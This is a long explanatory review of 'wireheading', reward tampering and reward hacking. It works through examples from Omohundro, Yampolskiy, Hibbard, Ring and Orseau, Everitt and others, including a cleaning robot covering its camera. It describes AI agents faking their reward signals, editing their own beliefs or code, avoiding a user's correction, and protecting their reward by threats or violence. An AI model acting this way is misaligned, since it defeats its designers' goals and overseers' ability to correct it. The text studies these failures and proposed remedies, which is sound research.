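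*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro thought one of these was a tendency to protect their utility functions, the rankings of outcomes that define their goals. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the chess machine considers a version of itself that adds to the counter. It predicts that this version will spend its time adding and win fewer games, so it rejects the change. Omohundro concluded that such machines would work hard to avoid becoming wireheads.

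The difficulty is in defining the goal. A register is easy to refer to in a program. A win at chess is only slightly harder because the rules are exact, but most things people want from machines have no such rules. The talk gives little idea of how to specify a clean office, for example, without mentioning a sensor that reports whether it is clean.

In his undated essay *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler defines wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems to get pleasure without doing useful work, and he traces the name to experiments on rodents. His main example is a very capable AI told to cool the planet. Its makers connect it to thermometers around the world and tell it to minimise the readings, so it puts the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

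The obvious remedy is to tell the AI that the temperature matters rather than the thermometer readings, but this requires the AI to have a sophisticated idea of what temperature is and how instruments measure it. Tyler also describes a machine that is supposed to find prime numbers but increases its tally without testing any numbers. He uses the same word for both machines, although the first manipulates its sensor readings and the second overwrites its score.

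Yampolskiy went further than either of them in treating "wireheading" as a scientific term. His abstract calls it a well-known concept in neuroscience, and the paper begins with Olds and Milner. It then repeats the popular story in which the rat loses all interest in food and dies early, without mentioning that in the experiments where rats did starve, they had only limited time to feed. Researchers who studied the rats called the procedure intracranial self-stimulation. "Wireheading" came from novelists, and once AI writers stopped crediting them, readers could easily mistake the word for a laboratory term and the novelists' additions for experimental results.

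### How far the word stretched

Yampolskiy defined wireheading broadly, as triggering the reward system directly instead of doing the things the reward is for. He suggested that under a slightly looser definition, human culture is full of it. Following Omohundro, he included forgers, who make money without producing anything people want to buy, and he added students who hack the school computer to raise their grades. He also listed contraception, because it separates the pleasure of sex from reproduction.

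He called what these people obtain "counterfeit utility". "Counterfeit" implies deception, as with forged banknotes, so the term fits contraception badly. A couple who don't want a child have not cheated themselves of anything, and they have no duty to evolution as they would to an employer. Calling their behaviour counterfeit assumes that the purpose of a desire is set by the process that produced it.

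For machines, Yampolskiy collected a series of scenarios from other people's writing. The table sorts most of them by what the machine alters.

| What the machine does | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Imitates the press of its reward button | The reward signal |
| Pays itself a million points for a task instead of one | The reward function |
| Changes its goal to something that would happen anyway | The reward function |
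| Revises its picture of the world so that part of its reward rule no longer applies | What the reward function works from |
| Repeats one small rewarding action for ever | Nothing in the reward process |
| Turns matter into memory to hold a larger score | The world, to make room for the signal |
| Subdues or kills people who might reduce its reward | The world, to protect the signal |
| Changes what people want | The people whose satisfaction earns it points |

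Yampolskiy lists two different failures as wireheading. In one, a machine gets stuck on one small rewarding action because its designers set the points badly. It has not interfered with anything, and the designers can correct the points. In the other, a machine kills people to protect its reward signal. Such a machine must be able to plan and to resist interference, and correcting the points may no longer be possible.

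Yampolskiy found that actual cases of machines wireheading were very rare, and both of his examples came from Eurisko. The rest of his survey was about future systems or mathematical models such as the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which lets an imaginary agent choose its own observations.

### Machines that wirehead people

The last row of the table comes closest to the sense in which an AI wireheads human beings. That possibility came up in a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard's 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines* proposed first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers could then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would receive positive reinforcement whenever people were happy.

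In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky objected that a machine which learned about happiness from smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Hibbard answered that any machine clever enough to do this would recognise human expressions better than people do, and such pictures would not fool it.

Hibbard's answer shows that the machine could tell a picture from a person, but the machine might still value both if it had learned a standard that both meet. The molecular smiles would exploit an error in the recogniser, but even a machine that recognised human happiness perfectly could produce it with drugs or electrodes, leaving people as wireheads.

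Yampolskiy's survey classifies this possibility in two ways. One of his wireheading scenarios is a machine that alters people so that they are perfectly happy with the universe as it is, and collects its points without having to do anything difficult. He also imagines a machine that is ordered to make everyone happy and does so by giving them a daily cocktail of drugs. He calls this "perverse instantiation", meaning the literal fulfilment of a badly worded wish, and describes it as a danger even from machines that don't wirehead. The people might be in the same condition in both cases, so whether the machine counts as wireheading seems to depend on whether the writer is thinking of its reward or its instructions.

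### Whether understanding is enough

Yampolskiy reported a growing consensus that a machine able to predict the results of changing itself would choose not to wirehead. Supporters of this view often cited a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would be more likely to kill if he wanted to.

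Yampolskiy objected that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, while a real agent has to guess. Even if a superintelligent machine were right about changes to itself 99 per cent of the time, it would make trillions of decisions a second, so he wrote that it would go astray as soon as somebody turned it on.

The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent. The chance of getting 100 such decisions right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of getting 500 right is under 1 per cent. But very few of a machine's decisions need to involve rewriting its goals, and it could avoid any change whose effects it doubted. The objection also concerns accidents, most of which would have nothing to do with seizing a reward. A machine that misjudged a change might end up slower, or with some strange new goal.

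He also suggested that an agent which fully understood its own design might decide that its real purpose was to fulfil goals of any kind, and could then switch to easy ones. This idea is very close to what Yudkowsky had called the wirehead fallacy, because it assumes that the agent cared about registering success all along. An agent that wants to win at chess gains nothing, by its own standards, from swapping chess for a goal it can achieve at once.

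Few writers supported blocking a machine's access to its own goals. Yampolskiy thought Lenat's approach would probably work for early systems but fail for superintelligent ones, which might hack the protection or pressure the designers. Omohundro expected a capable machine to treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build another machine to do the editing. Tyler imagined it hiring a third party to make the changes.

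Tyler set two conditions for an AI to be safe from wireheading. It must judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and those goals must accurately represent what it is supposed to bring about. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had mostly argued about the first condition, but Tyler thought most of the difficulty lay in the second. He also pointed out that nobody had rigorously proved that real systems would keep their goals once they could modify themselves, and that there was little experimental evidence either way.

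He worried most about neural networks that learn from positive and negative feedback, and about other systems based directly on reinforcement learning. He noted that such networks were also the only design for an intelligent machine that had been proven to work in practice, presumably because brains are built that way.

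## When an agent would have reason to seize its reward signal

Tyler's worry about reinforcement learning rests on an argument that several researchers have written out formally. It concerns what an agent would choose if it could plan well, and it has four premises:

1. The agent plans its actions to get as much future reward signal as it can.
2. It is able to affect whatever produces the signal.
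3. It knows this.
4. Interfering brings more reward than doing the work.

If all four premises are true, the agent interferes with its reward signal. It doesn't have to malfunction, crave anything or dislike the work. The conclusion follows directly, so people mostly dispute whether real machines would meet the premises and whether designers can build a capable agent that doesn't meet them.

### The cleaning robot and the premises

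The cleaning robot is able to interfere because its arm can reach the camera. Its designers could move the camera to the ceiling and run the scoring program on a computer in another building. Everitt and colleagues, like Omohundro, do not expect such barriers to hold a capable agent indefinitely, though a high ceiling may be enough to stop a small robot on wheels.

Knowledge is a harder condition to meet, because the robot has to predict that a cloth over the lens will produce a black picture and that a black picture will score 1. If it has only seen its score rise as litter disappeared, it may expect reward from clean floors but not from covering the lens. Everitt and colleagues argue that because people can easily see how such tricks would increase reward, an advanced learning system could in principle work it out too.

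The most disputed premise, and the one Turner objects to, is that a trained robot would plan to get reward at all. In the formal work, this is mostly true by definition, because the agents choose whichever action has the highest expected reward.

Finally, tampering has to bring the agent more reward than doing its task. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to gain by tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

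### How far ahead the robot looks

Suppose the camera now hangs high on a wall. Covering it takes three steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and after that it collects 1 on every step for ever. Cleaning pays an average of 0.7 a step, because people keep dropping litter. To compare endless streams of reward, researchers usually discount them, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only gᵗ of its face value. The discount factor g is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more patient robot. The totals are

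cleaning: 0.7 + 0.7g + 0.7g² + … = 0.7 / (1 − g)

covering: 0 + 0 + 0 + g³ + g⁴ + … = g³ / (1 − g)

Covering the camera therefore wins when g³ is greater than 0.7, which means a discount factor above about 0.89.

| Discount factor | Total from cleaning | Total from covering the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7.29 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 97.03 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, covering the camera gives the robot only slightly more reward than cleaning. If covering it took one more unrewarded step, the discounted total would fall to 6.56 and the robot would keep cleaning. A 5 per cent chance of being caught and permanently losing its reward would also deter it. With a factor of 0.99, the robot would accept up to 35 unrewarded steps, or a risk of more than one in four of losing all future reward. Designers often want a patient agent because useful work can take a long time to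 produce results, but patience also makes it worthwhile for the agent to spend a long time getting at the camera.

An agent that used its current utility function to score the state of the room would assign no value to covering the camera, whatever its discount factor, because the litter would still be on the floor.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which came out in 2011, Ring and Orseau extended the argument to agents that do not work for reward. Their delusion box sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. The environment sends out an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

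o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d changes nothing. The robot's cloth is a crude delusion box that turns every picture black.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all extremely capable learners that differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1 on every step |
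| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau worked out how high the probability P that the box exists must be for the reinforcement-learning agent to use it. Let r̄ be the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P, since it gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that it would give the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly sooner. For a robot that gets an average reward of 0.7 by cleaning, this threshold is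 about 77 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this sure, but a real robot might lack that knowledge.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence that the box works before using it. In the model, each step of delay halves the value of a success. If the agent could fake success in two steps or achieve it honestly in five, it would use the box once it gave the box a greater than one-in-eight chance of working.

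The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because the box can only return what the agent put in, which teaches the agent nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for a general AI. But most people want a machine to do things for them, such as cleaning the office, and this agent seeks only to learn. Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as arguments rather than strict proofs.

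### Idle or on guard

Ring and Orseau compared the reinforcement-learning agent's use of the box with human drug use. Unlike a human drug user, they noted, the agent can still reason and see what is happening around it, because it can replace its reward and leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, and Ring and Orseau thought this blindness was closer to the human case.

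They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could lose its reward. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The intact agent uses the box to give itself 1 on every step, so it receives full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Its best plan for getting reward is therefore to protect its code. Unlike Owen Jennison, who sat in his armchair until he died, this agent would watch for threats and avoid them. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

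The result depends on the agent's ability to predict what would happen to its own code. By contrast, a note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* says that the reinforcement learning agents of its day might "wirehead", in the sense of hijacking their own reward functions, but did not model themselves and so couldn't protect their hardware.

An agent's reason to interfere also depends on how it would do so. If the robot overwrites its score, it can still see someone coming to repair it, but if it covers its only camera, it cannot. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less incentive to corrupt its observations when its reward function uses the same ones, because the agent may need the information. A separate camera for the reward function is often a sensible precaution against tampering, but it removes this disincentive, because a robot that can reach that camera can cover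 it and still see through its own.

### A demonstration in a web browser

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed and gives more weight to simpler ones. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users were trying to teach it.

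No computer can run AIXI, but *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents simplified versions that run in a web browser. It includes a demonstration of wireheading, by which Aslanides meant an agent taking direct control of its reward signal or sensors. The agent searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the software can handle, about 10¹⁶.

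The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to the tile. Afterwards, Aslanides writes, it loses interest in anything useful because "every action is bliss". Every action now has the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. It also has no reason to protect the modified reward, because nothing in the maze threatens it.

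Aslanides built an agent to maximise reward and gave it a way to interfere with its reward signal, so the demonstration is poor evidence about what trained systems will do. It does show that the argument holds in a running program, and that the agent's behaviour depends on how far ahead it can plan. Until the tile was within six steps, the agent behaved just like one that would never tamper.

The same software exposed a weakness in some knowledge-seeking agents. Aslanides put a tile that produced random signals next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed there and watched the noise. A third, which scored observations by how much they changed its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored the maze. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also scores observations by their improbability, so it might resist the delusion box but still get stuck watching random noise.

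### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to keep the delusion box from being attractive. He called the box a formal version of wireheading, which he traced to Olds and Milner's rats. He started from the example of his own dogs, which were out of sight but which he believed were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He based this belief on a mental model of the house built from past observations, and he had no wish to deceive himself about how the dogs were.

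An agent of this kind works out its utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then uses the model to estimate the hidden state of the world, and scores that state:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The agent adds up the utility of each sequence, weighted by its probability.

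If a robot is 90 per cent sure that there is litter on the floor, and a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, its expected utility is 0.1. If it covers its camera with a cloth, the picture turns black, but the robot's history includes that action, so its model attributes the black picture to the cloth. The probability of a clean floor stays at 10 per cent, and the expected utility stays at 0.1. This is why Hibbard insisted that utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

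He tested the idea in a tiny artificial world with three true-or-false variables. They usually cycle through seven combinations in a fixed order, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one variable takes the wrong value and breaks the sequence. The agent can see two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace both readings with values of its choice, so it has a delusion box.

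Hibbard showed that the agent will leave its readings alone. If it invented them, it would have to guess from an increasingly outdated picture of the world, and after 50 steps there would be a 40 per cent chance that it had missed at least one break in the sequence. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, this agent aims to be right, but about something the box cannot change.

The proof depends on this uncertainty. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function would not assign a higher value to continued observation. He also acknowledges that he has given examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. Yampolskiy surveyed the subject soon afterwards and concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

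A designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model of the world. Hibbard imagines a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. A chess program's designers can supply the whole model in advance, but designers of a machine for the physical world can supply only descriptions and hope that they match the right things.

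Hibbard's method also needs an accurate model. He acknowledged this in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), but argued that agents without one would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

This is only partly reassuring, because a generally accurate model can still be wrong about one thing. Suppose the robot's model treats litter as gone once it is out of sight. It will predict that pushing everything under the rug will leave the floor clean. If the robot has never encountered a covered lens, it may also take a black picture as a sign that the room is tidy. In either case, the litter would remain even though the robot was maximising its estimate of the true state of the room, as Hibbard intended.

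### Judging tomorrow by today's reward function

Hibbard also writes in his note that he avoids methamphetamine because addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. This is Yudkowsky's argument about judging changes by present goals, applied to a person. Everitt and colleagues turn the argument into a design rule they call current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

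As before, let Θ_t stand for the settings of the reward function at time *t*. An ordinary agent, choosing an action at time *k*, adds up the rewards it expects to receive:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

The alternative agent predicts the same future states but scores all of them with the settings it has now:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

If the robot could rewrite its scoring program to give any picture a score of 1,000, the ordinary agent would expect that score at every step. The alternative agent would use its present program to score a future in which the floor was still dirty, and would find no benefit in the change.

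The rule does not specify what the agent should do about its future self, which may have a different reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent reverse these rewards and penalties itself.

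An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects both. A second agent judges plans by its current reward function, which mistakenly rewards rocks, and considers how later changes to that function would affect its behavior. It avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. A third agent plans as if its current reward function will control all its future actions, even though this may be false. It has no reason to seek or avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

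The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function is easier to correct, but it will not protect a good one from accidental damage. It may also undo its own work, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out. Designers have to choose between an agent that protects its goals and one that lets people change them.

These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that plans for later changes, the results also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, that agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

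Current-reward-function optimisation does not prevent tampering with the camera. The robot's present program gives 1 to any picture without litter, so it would score a future of black pictures highly. Everitt and colleagues treat corrupted inputs as a separate problem. They suggest combining current-reward-function optimisation with Hibbard's proposal, so that the current reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the room instead of its pictures.

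The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the encoding, the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. A modern neural network's internal state is much harder to interpret than a pair of numbers.

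### Reward as evidence

Both methods require somebody to write a good utility or reward function, and the appeal of reinforcement learning was that people could simply reward what they liked. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an agent that people could train with rewards but that would have no incentive to fake them. By wireheading they mean subverting the reward or other evidence that the agent receives. They write the observed reward as

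r = d_s(ř),

where ř is the true reward, which a judge gives to the state of the world s. The delusion function d_s describes what the agent's sensors do to that reward in the same state. If the sensors work properly, r equals ř. If the agent has jammed them at 1, r is 1 whatever the judge thinks. The agent sees only r.

In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about the judge's utility function and tries to maximise that utility. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does, so it has the same reason to seize its reward signal.

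They show why with a chess-playing agent that isn't sure whether it is supposed to win or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Both give 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose with its sensor jammed at 1, it will observe a loss followed by a reward of 1. By jamming the sensor, the agent creates evidence that fits only the second hypothesis. It will then conclude that it was supposed to lose, which is easier than winning, so it values the plan at 1.

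The remedy is to compare two predictions. One is the reward that the agent expects its sensor to report in a given state. The other is the reward that it would expect from its beliefs about the judge's utility function. In the jammed state, the sensor is certain to report 1, but the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter allow the agent only those actions for which the two predictions match. The value of an allowed action *a* then simplifies to

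V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the probability, before the reward arrives, that u is the judge's utility function. The sum runs over all the states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position.

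The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing some should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break this rule. The designers don't have to list every way to cheat, because a mismatch between the predictions rules out the tempting ones.

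In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. A second agent, whose choices were restricted, could choose only states with accurate sensors under most settings.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. They also assume that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are accurate. In the experiment, this required two states where the sensors were known to be accurate, and a designer may struggle to find such states for a complex machine. The rule also allows some tampering. In the chess example, the agent could jam its sensor at 0, although it would have no reason to.

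A more basic difficulty is that one possible utility function assigns value to the sensor's reading for its own sake. This function fits every reward the agent could receive, honest or faked, so no amount of reward can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent could start by giving it a probability too low to matter. The cleaning robot's designers must therefore build in some presumption that they care about the floor, because the scores alone are equally consistent with their caring about the scores.

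Everitt and colleagues later described a different way to learn what people want. The agent predicts which reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. The agent gains nothing by manipulating its users, because that cannot change what they would have done in the harmless case. It does gain from knowing more about what they would have done, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an incentive to seek information can cause trouble, for example if an agent forcefully interrogates its user.

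## Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking told apart

Tom Everitt co-wrote two of the papers behind these arguments, and they use "wireheading" differently. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter used it for an agent that interferes with the sensor reporting its reward. In the 2021 revision of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues used it for tampering with the reward function's code or output, and used another term for fooling the sensors. Both uses are reasonable, but the difference matters when reading the papers together because a fix for the sensor may not protect the reward function.

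Other authors distinguish the three terms differently. They agree on the clearest case, in which the cleaning robot overwrites its stored score, but disagree about cases where it acts less directly.

### One cause of reward hacking among six

Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any easy solution that maximises the objective the designer wrote down but violates the designer's intent. They call this a generalisation of the wireheading problem. They point out that, to an agent that maximises reward, a bug in the reward function is part of its environment, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

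Amodei and colleagues list six ways reward hacking can arise. An agent may see only part of what it has to achieve, so a robot rewarded for not seeing messes can close its eyes. A complicated program may contain a bug. A learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to some strange input. A measure may stop tracking the task once it is rewarded. For example, a cleaning robot scored on how much bleach it uses, because busy cleaners use more, may pour the bleach down the drain. A measure may also reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular. Finally, something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent may be able to replace it. They apply the word "wireheading" only to this last failure, which they think is particularly hard to avoid.

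On this account, the cleaning robot that covers its camera is hacking its reward without wireheading. But the account's example of wireheading is a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score, and the cleaning robot's score also comes from a sensor. Whether covering the camera is wireheading seems to depend on whether we think of the camera as the robot's eye or as part of the scoring machinery.

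A bug in *Super Mario* creates a similar overlap by letting a player run any code they like through a particular sequence of moves. Amodei and colleagues mention this as a hazard of complicated systems, while Everitt and colleagues use it as an example of wireheading. The list explains how reward hacking comes about, and one act can have two explanations.

### Six targets inside the agent

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, gave the word a much wider range. They define wireheading as corrupting an agent's internal structure to get the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its own memory and code are among the things it can change. Their scheme gives the cleaning robot six possible targets:

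- The reward signal: the robot overwrites its stored score.
- The reward function: it rewrites the scoring program so that every picture earns the maximum.
- The observation: it tapes a photograph of a clean office over the lens.
- The observation function: it alters the camera's software so that every scene comes out clean.
- The belief: it edits its own record of how clean the office is.
- The belief-forming routine: it rewrites the routine so that anything it sees counts as evidence of a clean office.

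The robot has a reason to interfere with something only if its reward depends on it. If the reward depended directly on the true state of the office, a doctored picture would not increase it. Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the robot's beliefs removes the reason to cover the camera, but those beliefs are also stored in memory. Majha and colleagues describe a robot that finds that memory and writes in whichever belief gives the highest reward. They are unsure whether a robot that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to do this. The answer probably depends on whether the robot judges the edit by its current beliefs or by those it would have afterwards.

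They also extended the browser demonstration by Aslanides, in which a tile let the agent replace its reward signal. They added tiles that corrupted the reward function, the observation and the observation function. The simulated agents wireheaded in these versions too, though those that didn't plan far enough ahead sometimes missed the opportunity.

Majha and colleagues conjecture that specification gaming is the only other way an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'. Their example is a program that learned to circle one spot collecting points in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* instead of finishing the course. The conjecture seems to assume that the agent is trying to maximise reward. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that a trained policy's goal need not be the reward function. A policy with some other goal could act against its designers' intentions without exploiting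 the reward function or tampering with it.

Their formal approach compares an agent with a counterpart that has no access to its own internal parts. The agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it chooses to act differently from that counterpart. A robot without that access would still push litter under the rug, so doing this is not wireheading. It could not overwrite its score and would have to do something else, so overwriting the score is wireheading. Putting a cloth over the camera lens is harder to classify, because it could be an attack on the robot's own parts or an ordinary act in the office.

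### Attacking the gauge

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets reward for raising the air pressure. He says the AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, alters the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire. He says the same if it sets the world's barometers to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. But he hesitates to call it wireheading if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the air pressure would really rise, even though the outcome would be terrible.

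By his definition, an agent wireheads when, instead of working towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. By "narrow" he means much smaller than whatever it measures. The channel can be inside or outside the agent, so barometers on the other side of the world count as channels.

Armstrong accepts that this is vague in borderline cases. If the domes grew and merged until one enclosed the planet, the AI would be doing its job, and there is no obvious size at which building domes stops being wireheading. A reader replied that no reasonably simple objective would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the domes do not really form a smooth series.

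That may be right about domes, but the circling boat is a borderline case. Armstrong thinks it probably isn't wireheading, because going round and hitting targets is most of the game. He would be readier to use the word if a program ran up its score by going in circles in *SimCity*, where the score is supposed to reflect building and running a whole city. He also doesn't usually count teaching to the test, since teachers drill pupils in skills and facts anyway.

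### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and they distinguish two kinds. Reward function tampering includes rewriting the function's code or its output, which they say people sometimes call wireheading. For instance, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update that always gives the maximum reward. Corrupting the feedback that trains the function is also reward function tampering. Input tampering means feeding the reward function false information. For instance, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

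Reward functions and their inputs also change for innocent reasons, so the definitions must distinguish improper changes. Designers rely on certain conditions, such as nobody altering the code, to bring the reward function into line with what they want. An agent tampers with the function when it makes one of these conditions fail, which it can do without changing the function itself. In the paper's grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent that walked around the user to avoid a correction was tampering because it kept a faulty function in place.

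An agent tampers with its reward function's inputs when it changes the relationship between those inputs and the features that matter to the task, beyond the range the designers intended. If the robot turns its head, the picture changes, but the relationship stays within that range. If it holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, so Everitt and colleagues compare the picture with the litter rather than with the state of the world as a whole.

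Their categories still overlap. They say that reward tampering excludes "gaming" the reward function, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input makes the function give the wrong reward.

In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao borrows both of their terms and reserves "wireheading" for tampering with the reward signal itself on its way to the learning algorithm. A robot that overwrites its stored score is therefore wireheading, while one that rewrites the scoring program is tampering with its reward function. Gao keeps specification gaming separate because an agent that games its specification still cares about the real world, though in the wrong way, while an agent that tampers no longer does.

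### A definition that ignores how the agent did it

Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined a property of reward functions instead of a kind of behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, credit them with the first formal definition of reward hacking. The reward function in use, the proxy, is unhackable relative to the true one if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total. If J(π) is the total that a policy π can expect to earn, then for every pair of policies

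J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

One pair of policies that breaks this rule is enough to make the proxy hackable. In the cleaning robot's day of 100 steps, suppose the true reward is one point for each step on which the office is really clean. If the robot bins the litter, it earns 60 points by both measures. If it pushes the litter under the rug, it earns 85 points from the camera's reward function but no true reward. The camera's reward function is therefore hackable, even if no robot ever learns to hide the litter.

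Covering the camera breaks the rule in the same way, with a proxy total of 99 points and a true total of 0. Overwriting the stored score is different, because the scoring program still computes 0. If the proxy total is what the program computes, the overwriting robot has gained nothing, and the definition excludes the one act that everybody calls wireheading. To include it, we have to define the proxy total by the signal the agent receives.

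### How the terms conflict now

Recent papers have not converged on a definition of wireheading. Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, say that an agent wireheads when it interferes with how its reward "is computed or observed". They then call wireheading a subset of reward hacking specific to the observation channel. The two definitions differ slightly because an agent that rewrites the scoring program interferes with the computation but can leave every observation alone. Africa and Ting contrast wireheading with the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, but that quantity is a poor guide to what they wanted.

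Metoyer equates wireheading with reward tampering in Everitt's sense. His agents have artificial needs, such as a need to see new views, that build up over time, and the agents get reward for relieving them. One extra action resets every need to zero. Metoyer points out that this is input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues do not use "wireheading" for input tampering. When an agent repeats a rewarding act in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, Metoyer calls it "farming" and treats it as reward hacking.

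Shihab and colleagues divide reward hacking into six kinds, including reward tampering and wireheading. They describe reward tampering as direct manipulation of the reward signal or of the mechanism that computes it, and wireheading as an agent's attempt to modify its own reward processing or perception. But their examples of wireheading include direct modification of the reward signal, so a robot that overwrites its score belongs in both categories. They also use "specification gaming" both as another name for reward hacking in general and as the name of one of the six kinds.

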